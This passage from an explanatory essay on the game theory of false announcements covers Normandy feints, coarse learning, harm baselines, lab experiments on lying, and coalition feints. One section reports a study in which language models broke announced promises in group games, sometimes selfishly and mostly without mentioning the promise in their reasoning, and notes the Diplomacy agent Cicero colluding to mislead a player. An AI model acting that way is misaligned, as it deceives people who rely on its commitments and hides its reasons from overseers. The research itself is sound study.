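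A sophisticated defender that hears "Calais" knows that half of these announcements come from truth-tellers, who will land there, and half from sophisticated attackers, who will land at Normandy. If it guards Calais, it has a 50% chance of losing 1, for an average loss of 0.5. If it guards Normandy, it has a 50% chance of losing 1.4, for an average loss of 0.7. So it guards Calais, even though it knows the announcement may well be false. If it hears "Normandy", the sender must be a liar heading for Calais, so it guards Calais again.

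The sophisticated attacker's lie therefore succeeds against both believers and sophisticated defenders, and earns 0.85. The reverse plan, announcing Normandy and landing at Calais, would catch only the believers and earn 0.45 × 1.4 = 0.63. This is Crawford's answer to an obvious question about 1944, which is why the Allies didn't pretend to attack Normandy and then take the easier site. In general, if *b* is the share of believers and *i* the smaller share of inverters, the Normandy landing is the better plan when

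*ab* + *i* < 1.

If there are three believers for every inverter, this holds until believers make up about 58 per cent of defenders. Above that share, the attacker should feint at Normandy, but Crawford doubts that believers are so common.

In the earlier example, a lie worked only if more than half of defenders were believers. Here 45 per cent is more than enough, because the presence of truth-tellers gives sophisticated defenders a good reason to guard Calais.

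The sophisticated defenders know exactly how often "Calais" means Normandy, so the lie does not fool them. They accept the smaller of two risks. Nor are they deceived under Sobel's definition, because no other message would have left them closer to the truth. After hearing "Calais", a sophisticated defender puts the chance of a landing in Normandy at 50 per cent. After hearing "Normandy", it would put the chance at zero. Only the believers end up with a false belief that an honest announcement would have prevented. They also lose the most, an average of 1.04 over all the attackers in this example, compared with 0.28 for an inverter and 0.20 for a sophisticated defender.

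The lie stops helping the attacker when sophisticated players are common on both sides. If sophisticated attackers outnumbered truth-tellers by more than 1.4 to 1, an announcement of "Calais" would precede an attack on Normandy so often that sophisticated defenders would start guarding Normandy, and sophisticated attackers would have to vary their plans. In the resulting equilibrium, sophisticated attackers and defenders both choose partly at random. The sophisticated defenders guard the site that believers leave exposed just often enough that each site is as well guarded overall as it would be without an announcement. The attacker's payoff returns to 0.58, and believers lose no more than anyone else, as long as there are enough sophisticated defenders to make up for the believers' mistakes.

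Crawford suggests that sophisticated types would become more common as long as they did better than the others, which would bring a population to about this point. If so, false plans should work best in situations that are new to the people involved, such as an invasion of France, which neither side could practise.

An experiment by Wang, Spezio and Camerer, which Crawford describes in a later lecture, gives some direct evidence that some recipients believe what they are told. A sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and reported a number to a recipient, who then chose an action from 1 to 5. The recipient wanted to match the true number, while the sender wanted an action 0, 1 or 2 steps higher. With a gap of 2, equilibrium theory predicts that reports carry no information and recipients ignore them. In fact, senders exaggerated, but their reports still tended to rise with the true number, and recipients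 trusted them more than was good for them. The choices closely matched those of people who reason one, two or three steps ahead from a starting point of honesty. However, these senders were reporting a fact rather than a plan, and their interests were not completely opposed to the recipients', so an enemy's stated plan ought to meet with more suspicion.

### Feints that use up resources

Hendricks and McAfee explain the same invasion without assuming that the defenders were credulous. In their model, a feint weakens the real attack by diverting resources from it.

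In the simplest version, only one of two sites matters, and only the attacker knows which. The attacker divides one unit of force between them. The defender doesn't see the division but receives a signal that points to one of the sites. If a site receives a share *x* of the force, the signal points to it with probability *p*(*x*), which rises from 0 when *x* = 0 to 1 when *x* = 1 and equals 1/2 when the force is evenly split. The defender then divides its own unit of force between the sites. The attacker's payoff is its force at the site that matters minus the defender's force there.

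Here the defender can't ignore the signal. If it did, the attacker would have no reason to feint and would send all its force to its real target. The signal would then be perfectly accurate, and the defender would be wrong to ignore it. So the signal always influences the defender to some extent, which gives the attacker a reason to distort it. How much force the attacker diverts to the feint depends on how sharply the signal changes with the division of force.

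Hendricks and McAfee call the signal *noisy* if *p*(*x*) is always closer to 1/2 than *x* is. A small diversion is then enough to cause confusion, and the attacker always sends more than half its force to the real target. Suppose, for example, that

*p*(*x*) = 1/2 + 4(*x* − 1/2)³

and that the defender sends everything to the site the signal indicates. The attacker then chooses *x* to maximise *x* − *p*(*x*), which gives *x* ≈ 0.79. It spends about 21 per cent of its force on the feint, and the defender still goes to the right place about 60 per cent of the time.

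The signal is *revealing* if *p*(*x*) is always further from 1/2 than *x* is. With such a signal, small feints no longer hide anything. A large feint would work if the defender didn't expect it, but if the attacker always used one, the defender would take the signal to mean the opposite. The attacker therefore has to be unpredictable. Sometimes it sends everything to the real target, and at other times it sends the larger part of its force elsewhere as a diversion and attacks with the rest.

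In the extreme case, the signal always points to the attacker's larger force, yet the defender can still not know where the decisive battle will be. The attacker sends either all of its force or just under half to the real target, and the defender puts three quarters of its own force where the signal points. A full attack yields 1 − 3/4 = 1/4, and a sneak attack yields very nearly 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4, so the attacker is willing to mix the two.

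An attacker whose preparations are almost invisible has an expected payoff of 1/2. As the preparations become easier to see, the payoff falls to zero at the boundary between the two cases, where *p*(*x*) = *x*, and then rises towards 1/4. Past that boundary, the attacker gains from more visible preparations because it can create a convincing false threat with less of its force.

Hendricks and McAfee place Normandy in the noisy case. The main army went to the real target, as their model predicts. The bombing fits the model less well, since two thirds of the bombs the Allies dropped on the two areas fell on the decoy.

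Crawford raised three objections to an early version of the model. One is that faking an invasion took so few resources that it was closer to cheap talk than to a large diversion of force. This is true of the inflatable tanks and the radio scripts, but not of the bombs. The Allies also had to give away true information to keep their double agents credible. Still, the phantom armies took far less than the fifth of the attacking force in the example above, and the Germans kept nineteen divisions waiting for them, so the resources used in the feint probably don't explain most of its success.

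Crawford also objected that the model treats the two sites alike, so it can't explain why the Allies feinted at Calais and landed in Normandy instead of the reverse. Hendricks and McAfee report that making the sites unequal did not qualitatively change how the players behave. But the attacker still chooses its target at random, and Crawford's objection was that a theory should not leave this choice to chance. His own model explains the choice better, though it may make it look more calculated than it was. According to Donovan, Allied planners began serious work on the deception only after finishing the invasion plan in July 1943. They may have chosen the site with weaker defences first and looked for a suitable lie afterwards.

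The third objection seems the most serious. The equilibrium requires each side to know how the other reasons and to randomize its actions in exact proportions, which depend on details of the signal. Players might learn to do this over hundreds of rounds, but Germany faced one invasion. Crawford's explanation requires less of players, though still a lot. His sophisticated players must know how common liars and believers are, which he argues people can learn from other conflicts. He also argues that when sophisticated players are rare, their best strategies follow from at most three steps of reasoning.

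### Records that are accurate but too coarse

The believers in Crawford's model follow a fixed rule, but the recipients in *A Theory of Deception* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2010) learn from experience. They have correct information and update their beliefs properly, yet they are deceived because their information groups different situations together.

An example from an earlier version, Ettinger and Jehiel (2005), in *Towards a Theory of Deception*, concerns the idea that liars avoid eye contact. Suppose half of all people are honest and always look others in the eye. The other half are manipulative and find eye contact slightly unpleasant, so they make it only when they have something to gain, which is in 10 per cent of encounters. Someone who keeps a single record of all encounters will find that the share of eye contact that comes from honest people is

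0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.91.

The figure is correct, but it is useless in encounters where manipulators have something to gain. Everyone makes eye contact in those encounters, so the chance that the other person is honest remains one half. Announced plans can mislead in the same way. A recipient may know that a sender carries out nine in ten announced plans, but not notice that the exceptions all fall on important days.

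Ettinger and Jehiel show that this can happen even when one player's gain is the other's loss. Two players meet twice, and in each round the first player receives the following payoff from the second.

| | Second player: Left | Second player: Right |
|---|---|---|
| First player: Up | 5 | 3 |
| First player: Down | 0 | 7 |
| First player: Bottom | 5.5 | 0 |

If both players are fully rational, the first can expect 70/9, or about 7.8, over the two rounds. Now suppose the first player is equally likely to be a plodder, who plays Up both times, or a schemer, who plays Up and then Down. The second player knows that plodders always play Up and that schemers play Up half the time, but not in which round schemers do so.

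When the second player sees Up in the first round, it concludes that it is facing a plodder with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25) = 2/3. The correct probability is 1/2, since both types open with Up. It now thinks that another Up has a probability of 5/6, so it plays Right to keep its loss to 3. The schemer plays Down and gains 7. Together with the 5 it gained in the first round, when the second player chose Left, this gives the schemer 12. Its opening Up served as a false announcement about its second move. It gave up half a point in the first round, because Bottom would have earned 5.5 against Left, but gained much more in the second. Across both types of opponent, the second player loses 10 on average, although it could have limited its expected loss to 7.8 by ignoring everything it saw and choosing at random in the right proportions.

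Social psychologists have long documented a similar habit, the *fundamental attribution error*, in which people explain behaviour by someone's character and give too little weight to the situation. *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts* (Jehiel, 2026) also gives a more practical reason for coarse records. Complex situations hardly ever repeat exactly, so anyone who wants to learn from the past has to group cases together. In the theory, each situation counts towards a group's average in proportion to how often it occurs, so people's behaviour in common situations largely determines what others expect of them in rare ones.

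The theory's weak point is the choice of groups. In nearly all applications so far, as Jehiel acknowledges, the theorist assumes them. A different grouping can give a different prediction, so the theory can fit many episodes after the fact. It could easily be applied to Garbo, for instance. A handler who counted how many of Garbo's reports came true, without asking whether they had arrived in time to be useful, would have rated him highly after the warning about the landings. This account is plausible, but that is not evidence that the Germans kept their records that way.

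### Not knowing what kind of sender it is

A recipient can also be wrong about a particular sender without making any mistake in its reasoning. Suppose a guard announces, "I will fight anyone who tries this gate." A share *f* of guards are brave and would do it, though they would rather not have to. The rest are timid and would run away. An intruder gains 1 by entering if the guard runs, loses 3 if the guard fights, and gets nothing if it stays away. Every guard makes the same announcement, so the intruder learns nothing from hearing it. It should enter only if

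(1 − *f*) − 3*f* > 0,

which means that fewer than a quarter of guards are brave. If 80 per cent are brave, it should stay away. It will then sometimes retreat from a guard that would have run, but it can't do better by being more suspicious. A timid guard that admitted the truth would lose the gate, so the lie pays. The weak army that defends like a strong one, in the war game that Sahbane and colleagues used, deceives its enemy in the same way.

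This works because the two sides' interests partly align. A brave guard and an intruder both want to avoid a fight, and timid guards benefit because brave ones make the intruder cautious. If fewer than a quarter of guards were brave, the intruder would enter whatever it heard, and a brave guard would need more than an announcement to stop it.

Game theorists have applied this reasoning to homeland security, where a defender may know things about itself that an attacker does not. The defender must decide whether to disclose its defences truthfully, lie about them or keep them secret. Its choice depends partly on the costs of secrecy and deception, and if both are high enough, it always tells the truth.

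### Where the explanations differ

The four explanations make different assumptions about the recipient, and they imply different limits on how long a lie can go on working.

| Explanation | What the recipient gets wrong | What keeps the lie profitable | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortal players (Crawford) | Believers take the message literally | Believers, and truth-tellers among whom a liar can hide | Many sophisticated players on both sides |
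| Costly feints (Hendricks and McAfee) | Nothing, on average | A signal too informative to ignore | A signal that tracks the division of force one for one |
| Coarse records (Ettinger and Jehiel) | It applies an overall average to a special case | Routine situations that outnumber important ones | Separate records for important situations |
| Unknown type of sender | Nothing, on average | Enough senders who mean what they say | Too few such senders |

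Normandy is consistent with all three explanations, since a believer, a sophisticated defender worried about truth-tellers, and a commander who trusted Garbo's overall record would all have kept troops at Calais. Repeated encounters would be more informative. If lies succeed because some recipients reason only a step or two ahead, they should succeed less often as those recipients gain experience. If lies succeed because recipients rely on coarse records, experience may not help, because each new case goes into the same misleading average. If everyone is already rational, recipients have no mistake to unlearn, so feints and bluffs should continue at a steady rate.

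The best defence also differs. A recipient facing a declared enemy whose messages take no effort or resources to send can protect itself by ignoring them. Ignoring the evidence would be a mistake against an attacker that has to move real forces to create a false impression, because some of what the recipient sees is true. A recipient with a long record of a sender's announcements should check how often the sender kept its word when it had the most to gain by breaking it.

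## When does a false announcement harm the agent that acts on it, and when does it help?

An intruder that believes a guard's false announcement walks into a trap, which seems clearly harmful. Measuring the harm requires comparing the intruder's outcome with a baseline, and the two natural baselines are what would have happened if the guard had told the truth and if it had said nothing.

Let *u*(*m*) be the payoff a recipient can expect when it responds to message *m*, given what the sender really goes on to do. If the sender makes a false announcement *f*, then

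loss against the truth = *u*(*t*) − *u*(*f*)

loss against silence = *u*(*s*) − *u*(*f*)

where *t* is an honest announcement of the sender's real plan and *s* is no message at all. A negative loss is a gain. The sender does the same thing in every case, and only the message differs. An intruder that believes "north" goes to the guarded gate and gets 0. It would have got 1 after an honest "south", and 1/2 from a coin toss if the guard had kept quiet. It therefore loses 1 against the truth and 1/2 against silence.

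The two losses can also have opposite signs. Suppose Susan, one of the two friends looking for a restaurant, tells Roberto that she will be at Eatery 2 at seven, but plans to arrive at half past because he is usually late. Roberto believes her, arrives on time, and has to wait, which lowers his payoff from 3 to 2. If she had said nothing, he would have had to guess which of three good restaurants she was going to, and his expected payoff would have been at most 3 × 1/3 = 1. The lie left him 1 worse off than the truth would have, but at least 1 better off than silence.

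Sobel measures damage against the other messages the sender could have sent. He considers using the recipient's prior beliefs as the baseline, which amounts to comparing the message with silence, but objects that a sender could then have no message that avoids deception. Silence still seems the right baseline for a recipient deciding whether to listen to someone at all. The truth is a better baseline for judging the sender, because the sender could usually have told the truth.

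Even a true message can do damage by Sobel's measure. In Haubrich's example, a regulator whose preferred level of bank risk is 0.49 truthfully says "low", and the bank chooses about 0.29, although its own ideal is about 0.53. If the regulator had falsely said "medium", the bank would have chosen about 0.71, which is closer to its ideal. Sobel points out that such damage can occur in equilibrium and that the recipient may know this. The recipient accepts occasional bad results because it does better on average by listening than by ignoring every message.

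### A broken promise at dinner

In the *Diner's Dilemma*, a group agrees to split the bill equally before anyone orders. In the version that *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* uses, a cheap dish costs 2 and gives enjoyment worth 5, while an expensive dish costs 8 and gives enjoyment worth 10. A diner's payoff is its enjoyment minus its share of the bill. If all five diners order the cheap dish, the bill is 10 and each gets 5 − 2 = 3. If one of them announces that it will order the cheap dish but then orders the expensive one, the bill rises to 16 and each share to 3.2. The diner who broke the promise gets 10 − 3.2 = 6.8, and the other four get 5 − 3.2 = 1.8 each.

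The lie lowered the payoff of each of the four by 0.2, although each got 1.2 less than if the promise had been kept. The announcement matters only to diners who will order cheap as long as everyone else does. A diner who cares only about its own payoff orders expensive whatever the others say, because the dish brings 5 more in enjoyment and adds only 6/5 = 1.2 to its share of the bill. If the four had heard an honest "I'm having the expensive dish", they would all have ordered it too, and everyone would have got 10 − 8 = 2, which is 0.2 more than the four got after the lie. The lie didn't cause the remaining loss of 1, which is the difference between everyone ordering cheap and everyone ordering expensive, because the liar was never going to order cheap.

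Sobel makes the same distinction between harm from a message and harm from the sender's action. Someone who divides a sum of money and keeps most of it hurts the other person without misleading anyone. In the dinner example, the lie raises the group's total payoff from 10 to 14, but the liar gains more than 4, which leaves the rest of the group with less than before.

### A threat that saves the person it misleads

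An authority orders the residents of a valley to leave because of a possible flood. It announces a fine of 20 for anyone who stays, but does not intend to collect it. Leaving costs a resident 10, and being there in a flood costs 100. The resident thinks the chance of a flood is 1 per cent, but the true chance is 30 per cent.

Without the threat, the resident expects staying to cost 1 and leaving to cost 10, so it stays. With the threat, it expects staying to cost 1 + 20 = 21, so it leaves. It pays 10 instead of a true expected cost of 30, saving 20. If the authority had honestly announced that it would not collect the fine, the resident would have stayed, as it would have after silence, so the lie helps by both measures.

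This result depends on the numbers. The resident gains only if the true chance of a flood is above 10 per cent. At 5 per cent, the same lie would cost it 5. Even at 30 per cent, no flood comes seven times in ten, and the resident has then spent 10 for nothing. The gain of 20 is an average over both outcomes:

0.3 × 90 − 0.7 × 10 = 20.

The authority must also be better informed than the resident and want the resident to be safe. The resident's gain harms nobody else here, but a lie can also help its recipient while harming a third party, as the guard's lie to the shopkeeper did.

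The authority could also have sent the true message that the chance of a flood is 30 per cent, and a resident who believed it would have left too. The empty threat helps the resident more than the truth only if they distrust the forecast but take the fine seriously. Sobel mentions similar cases, such as a doctor who withholds the details of a terminal diagnosis and a person who deceives someone to stop them from doing something self-destructive.

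### Two objections

Some people think a lie is wrong even if it leaves the recipient better off. Gneezy (2005), in *Deception*, notes that St Augustine considered every lie a sin and that Immanuel Kant was just as uncompromising. A milder objection is that the decision to stay or go belonged to the resident, and the authority took control of it by inventing a bad consequence of staying. The resident may also have had reasons to stay that the calculation leaves out, such as a sick animal that can't be moved.

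One reply is that the resident was not making an informed choice. It underestimated the expected cost of staying by 29, and the false fine made up for 20 of that. The resident could still act on strong reasons of its own. If leaving would cost it 25, it would stay despite the threat, because it would expect staying to cost only 21. The fine moves only residents whose cost of leaving is below 21, and all of them gain, because the true expected cost of staying is 30. A false fine of 50 would be harder to defend, since it would drive out residents who had good reason to stay even at the true risk.

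This reply addresses the worry about hidden reasons, but not the objection to manipulation itself. The authority might ask residents in advance for permission to bluff in emergencies. Many might agree, but they would then have reason to doubt the next threat.

Some evidence suggests that recipients resent deception apart from any loss it causes. In *Truth or Consequences*, Brandts and Charness (2003) had one player announce an intended move before both players chose, and then let the recipient pay to punish the sender. Recipients were more than twice as likely to punish an unfavourable move if it followed a deceptive message. A measure that counts only payoffs from the game misses this resentment. However, these senders had acted against the recipient's interests, so the results don't show whether people would resent a lie that had protected them from harm.

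The second objection is that residents who discover the bluff may stop trusting evacuation orders. Suppose they discover it with probability *d* and then ignore the next *k* orders, each of which would have saved them 20. The lie gains them 20 now and loses them 20*dk* later on average, so it is worthwhile only if *dk* is less than 1. With a 25 per cent chance of discovery, the authority can justify the lie if residents would ignore three later orders, but not if they would ignore five.

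If everyone obeys an empty threat, there are no fines to collect, and a bluffing authority looks the same as a sincere one. But in a large valley, someone will usually have a reason to stay, and the neighbours will hear that no fine arrived. An authority that really intended to collect the fine would persuade the same residents to leave and would not risk being exposed. The case for the empty threat is therefore strongest when collecting the fine would be impossible or very expensive.

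### How often people lie when the lie hurts or helps

Gneezy tested whether people take the other side's loss into account when they lie. A sender knew how two options would divide money between the two players and claimed that one of them would earn the recipient more. The recipient, who did not know the divisions, then chose an option. If the recipient followed a lie, it gained the sender $1 or $10 and cost the recipient $1 or $10. Other participants chose between the same two divisions themselves, so they could take the larger payment without lying.

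| Sender's gain | Recipient's loss | Senders who lied (per cent) | Chose the selfish division when no lie was needed (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | 36 | 66 |
| $1 | $10 | 17 | 42 |
| $10 | $10 | 52 | 90 |

Senders lied about half as often when the lie cost the recipient $10 instead of $1, though their own gain was the same. In every row, fewer people took the money when it required a lie. In *Would I Lie to You?*, Hurkens and Kartik (2009) suggested more simply that there may be just two kinds of people, those who never lie and those who lie whenever they prefer the result. Among people who want the selfish division, the shares willing to lie for it are roughly 55, 40 and 58 per cent (36/66, 17/42 and 52/90), which are similar enough to fit this explanation. If it is right, a large loss to the recipient reduces lying mainly because fewer people want the result.

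In a more recent experiment, Gneezy and Kajackaite (2020) studied senders who could earn money by lying to the experimenter. Here too, senders lied less when their gain came at another participant's expense.

Erat and Gneezy (2011), in *White Lies*, distinguish two kinds of lie that help the recipient. *Altruistic* white lies do so at the liar's expense, while *Pareto* white lies help the liar too. To test the second kind, they told 102 senders that a die had come up 2, and each sender reported a number to a recipient. If the recipient then chose 2, both players received $20. If the recipient chose any other number, both received $30. The recipient did not know these payments. Both players therefore gained $10 if the recipient followed a lie, yet 35 per cent of senders told the truth. Erat and Gneezy concluded that many people dislike lying in itself. Senders were even less willing to tell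 an altruistic lie. According to *Are People Willing to Tell Pareto White Lies?* (2020), a review of this research, the gap between the two kinds of lie was around 20 to 30 percentage points.

In *Who never tells a lie?*, Vanberg (2017) suspected that some truth-tellers were trying to mislead. He repeated the experiment with 106 senders in Heidelberg and asked them what they expected. Again, about 30 per cent told the truth, but 24 of these 32 expected the recipient to choose a different number, which would give both players the higher payment. For most of them, telling the truth was a way of getting the recipient to guess wrong. The senders had nothing to gain by answering accurately, so Vanberg treated their answers as suggestive and ran new experiments.

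In one of these, 36 students played in fixed pairs, and both members of a pair knew that they would always receive the same amount. Senders could therefore be fairly sure that recipients would follow their reports. In half the cases, both players earned more if the recipient guessed wrong, and senders lied in all 72 of them. In another version, recipients could first say whether they would follow the report. In rounds where a wrong guess paid more, two recipients said they would not follow it, and their senders told the truth. Every sender seems to have sent whatever message would help the pair.

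This weakens Erat and Gneezy's conclusion considerably, but studies with other designs have found more reluctance. Of the 13 studies in the review, ten found that a significant share of people avoided lies that would have helped both sides. In one of the ten, supervisors marked other people's work and could raise both their own pay and the worker's by misreporting the result. They did so in 41 of 111 cases, and told selfish lies about as often, in 29 of 74 cases. Nine of the studies compared the two kinds of lie. Five found more willingness to tell the mutually beneficial kind, and four found no difference. Vanberg suggests that people may be more reluctant when the lie goes to the experimenter, who pays for it.

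Most of these lies concern a number or an amount of money, and people may be more hesitant to lie about their own plans, as they were in the experiments by Serra-Garcia and colleagues. Still, many liars seem to care about harm to the recipient, and few people seem to refuse to tell a lie when they are sure it will help everyone involved.

### Promises that language models break

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* applies a similar classification to AI agents. The experimenters gave nine language models from six companies a set of six games. Three of the games offer two actions:

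- the Diner's Dilemma;
- the Volunteer's Dilemma, in which someone must give up a small reward or everyone who holds back suffers a large loss;
- El Farol Bar, in which going out is enjoyable only if fewer than half the group go.

In the other three, the model picks a number from 0 to 5. The number is how many fish it takes from a lake that collapses if the group takes too many, how many tokens it puts into a shared fund, or how much effort it makes when the group's reward depends on its least active member.

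Each model was placed in a group of three to five agents and received the rules, an announcement it had supposedly made, and the other agents' announcements. It then chose its real action. The experimenters tested every distinct combination of announcements five times and took the most common answer for each.

The paper classifies each broken promise into one of four types by comparing its result with that of a kept promise, assuming everyone else did what they had announced. In one fishing example, three agents can take at most nine fish in total without collapsing the lake. The model has announced 2, and the other two have announced 4 each. If the model keeps its promise, the total is 10, the lake collapses and nobody gets anything. If it takes 1 instead, the others still get 4 each and all three agents are better off, so the broken promise is *win-win*. If it takes none, it saves the lake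 for the others but gains nothing itself, so the broken promise is *altruistic*.

| Class of broken promise | Model's own payoff | Group's welfare | Average rate (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Higher | No worse | 72.9 |
| Selfish | Higher | Worse | 38.4 |
| Altruistic | No higher | Better | 27.7 |
| Sabotaging | No higher | No better | 19.3 |

Each rate is a share of the situations in which that type of broken promise was possible, so the four rates don't add up to 100 per cent. Overall, models broke their announcements 56.6 per cent of the time, ranging from 29.4 per cent for Qwen3-30B to 68.2 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. Group size made little difference.

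The name "win-win" overstates the benefit, because the others need not gain anything. An agent that backs out of volunteering when somebody else has also volunteered gets 1 instead of 0, and nobody is worse off. The experimenters take the gap between the first two rates as a sign that most models are less willing to exploit others than to profit harmlessly. This may be right, but chances to profit selfishly and harmlessly mostly arise in different games. In the Diner's Dilemma, every profitable broken promise is selfish, and with five diners, six of the nine models broke every promise to order the cheap meal.

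The overall rate of broken promises also depends on how the experimenters assigned the announcements. An agent that ignored its announcement and always made the same choice would break half its promises in the games with two actions and five-sixths in the games with six, which averages 66.7 per cent. GPT-5-mini's overall rate was exactly 66.7 per cent, and the rates for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash were close to it. These models may have looked for the best action and ignored the promise.

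The models' stated reasoning partly supports this. Another model, GPT-5.1, graded the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises on a five-point scale. In 49.6 per cent of cases, the reasoning did not mention the announcement, and in another 4.3 per cent it mentioned the announcement but did not acknowledge the change. In about 30 per cent, it acknowledged the change in neutral terms, such as "reconsidering". It used explicit language such as "lie" or "break promise" in only 4.7 per cent. In the other 11.5 per cent, the model reasoned strategically, for example about what the others could see or might do. The experimenters conclude that most models break promises without expressing any awareness of it. But if a neutral acknowledgement counts as awareness, this is true of only four of the nine models.

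GPT-5-mini didn't mention the announcement in its reasoning in 83 per cent of the cases where it broke a promise, compared with 19 per cent for Qwen3-235B. The reasoning also doesn't reliably show a model's motives. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it had announced a catch of 0 to encourage the others to catch more, although the experimenters had chosen that announcement.

That design gave every model the same temptations, but it limits what we can learn about deception. The models had not chosen their promises and were instructed to maximise their own payout. The other agents existed only as text in the prompt, so no recipient formed a false belief or acted differently because of one. The experiment therefore measures broken promises, not successful deception, and we can't use it to calculate either of the recipient's two losses. Experiments in which models write their own announcements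 and play each other repeatedly come closer to measuring successful deception.

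## How can a false announcement serve a coalition against a third party?

The guard's lie to the shopkeeper about patrolling the north gate helped the shopkeeper and hurt the intruder. A *coalition feint* is a false plan that benefits the sender and one or more partners at a third party's expense. How well it works and how fair it is to the partner depend partly on what the partner knows.

Sometimes the partner knows that the public plan is false. The British and American planners of the Normandy deception shared the secret, and Cicero, an AI system that plays the board game Diplomacy, agreed with the player of Germany to mislead the player of England. An informed partner can refuse to take part or coordinate its own moves with the real plan, but it can also leak or sell the plan.

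The sender may instead deceive the partner too, and the partner may still gain, as the shopkeeper did. A partner that believes the announcement can't reveal that it is false, and doesn't have to pretend to believe it. But its false belief may lead it to do something the sender did not foresee. For example, the shopkeeper may carry the day's takings out through the north gate because it expects the guard to be there, and meet a robber with no guard nearby.

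A sender can also use a deceived partner as a decoy. Suppose the guard promises to keep thieves away from the south gate, so the shopkeeper leaves its stock there. The guard actually plans to hide until an intruder is busy smashing crates, then make an arrest. The guard gains, while the shopkeeper and the intruder both lose. This is not a coalition feint, but the shopkeeper can't tell the difference until the intruder is already smashing the crates.

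### Trust inside the coalition

Suppose two armies, A and B, can each attack one of two sites, and C can guard only one. A publicly announces an attack on the left site. C believes this and guards the left. A learns from a spy which site C is guarding, but B does not know. For all B knows, C has seen through the announcement and is waiting on the right. A will attack whichever site is unguarded, and it privately tells B where to go.

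| | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| B joins A on the right | 3 | 3 |
| B goes left and meets C | *s* | −2 |

If A says "join me on the right" and B believes it, A gets a payoff of 3. If A says "join me on the left" and then goes right alone, B becomes a decoy and A gets *s*. So A will tell B the truth only if *s* is below 3. *s* might be 1 if A is too weak to hold the site alone, or 4 if A can keep B's share of the plunder.

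Suppose B knows that *s* is 4. B then learns nothing from the message "join me on the right", because A would also send it if C were waiting on the right, so that A could attack the left while C dealt with B. In Farrell and Rabin's terms, the message is not self-signalling. B can do no better than toss a coin, which gives it an average of (3 − 2)/2 = 0.5, so B gets little of the benefit even though the public lie has fooled C.

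B could pay A to be loyal. If B pays A an amount *t* after a joint attack, A gets 3 + *t* by being honest and 4 by betraying B, so any *t* above 1 makes A's word credible. B would pay up to 2.5, since that leaves it no worse off than with a coin toss. In general, a payment can keep A loyal as long as *s* is below 5.5, but A has to trust B to pay.

If B doesn't know *s*, it has to estimate how likely A is to be loyal. Let *p* be the probability that *s* is below 3. If B follows A's advice, its expected payoff is

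3*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 2,

which is better than a coin toss if *p* is above 1/2. If 80 per cent of possible partners are loyal, B should follow the advice and can expect 2, although one time in five it will find C waiting. The disloyal partner profits from being hard to tell apart from loyal ones, just as a timid guard profits from the existence of brave ones.

### One message, two audiences

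A needs to message B privately because C would hear a public message. Farrell and Gibbons (1989) studied how a second listener changes what a sender can credibly say in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*. In their model, the sender knows which of two states of the world is true. Each of two listeners, Q and R, chooses between two actions and wants the one that fits the true state.

The sender's payoff is the sum of what it gets from each listener. In state 1, it gets *v*₁ if Q chooses the fitting action and 0 if Q chooses the other. In state 2, it gets *v*₂ or 0. The corresponding amounts for R are *w*₁ and *w*₂. A negative amount means that the sender would rather the listener got it wrong. When the sender talks to Q alone, it has no reason to lie if neither *v*₁ nor *v*₂ is negative, and the same goes for R and the two *w*s. When it speaks in public, both listeners hear the same thing, so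 it has no reason to lie if

*v*₁ + *w*₁ ≥ 0 and *v*₂ + *w*₂ ≥ 0.

A sender that would be honest with each listener in private will also be honest in public, but honesty in public does not guarantee honesty in private. The most interesting cases have names, which are listed here with example numbers.

| | *v*₁, *v*₂ | *w*₁, *w*₂ | Credible in private? | Credible in public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
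| One-sided discipline | 3, 3 | −1, −1 | To Q only | Yes |
| Mutual discipline | 3, −1 | −1, 3 | To neither | Yes |
| Subversion | 1, 1 | −3, −3 | To Q only | No |

In *mutual discipline*, a speaker whom neither listener would believe in private is credible when it addresses both in public. A firm wants the agencies that rate its bonds to think its profits are high and its union to think they are low, so neither would believe what it said in private. Suppose that when profits are high, a good rating is worth 3 to the firm and the resulting wage demands cost it 1. When profits are low, modest wage demands are worth 3 and a poor rating costs 1. The firm then does best to tell everyone the truth, because a public lie would save it 1 with one listener and lose it 3 with the other.

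In *subversion*, the presence of a second audience makes communication less honest. Farrell and Gibbons suggest that heads of state who had to negotiate entirely in public might only posture, because they want to impress voters. Similarly, people may write less honest letters of recommendation if the subject will read them.

Battaglini and Makarov, in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, tested this kind of game in a laboratory. Adding a second audience clearly changed communication between the sender and the first audience, and more information got through in games where the theory allows honest talk. However, the theory's result about public honesty depends on there being only two states. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, found that with three kinds of sender, information can sometimes flow in private even though no public message is credible.

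A sender may also prefer to stay silent, even when both audiences would believe an announcement. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss who has decided which of two employees to promote. Suppose that, compared with leaving, staying is worth 3 more to the employee who is promoted and 1 less to the other. If each sees an even chance of promotion, staying is worth 1 more on average, so both stay. An honest announcement would make the employee who was passed over leave. A boss who wants to keep both will therefore avoid a credible public statement, though the boss may be happy to give each a private reassurance that carries no information.

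### A private channel

Farrell and Gibbons treat public and private talk as separate games, but in a coalition feint the sender uses both. Their payoffs suggest that this can make lying worthwhile. In their example of one-sided discipline, a public lie gains the sender 1 from R but loses it 3 from Q. If the sender can first tell Q the truth in private, the public lie no longer misleads Q, and the sender keeps the gain of 1. Q's presence protects R only while Q has to rely on the public message. If R learns of the private channel, it should stop believing public statements; otherwise it will be deceived.

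When the conflict with R is severe enough for subversion, Farrell and Gibbons expect the sender to inform Q in private and tell R nothing useful. A does something similar with B and C, except that C believes the public message, whereas R in their model is rational and ignores it.

The private channel helps A and B even if C ignores the announcement. Suppose C guards a site at random, any attacker who meets C gets −2, and *s* is 1. If A and B also choose at random without talking, they average 0 each. If A privately tells B which site it has picked, they arrive together and average 0.5 each. A has no reason to mislead B, because A would average −0.5 by attacking alone. When C believes the public lie, A and B get 3 each, of which 0.5 comes from coordinating in secret and 2.5 from deceiving C.

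Farrell and Gibbons leave open what a listener should infer when a speaker chooses to tell it something privately rather than publicly. B can infer little, because a loyal partner would speak privately to keep the plan from C, but a partner looking for a decoy would also speak privately.

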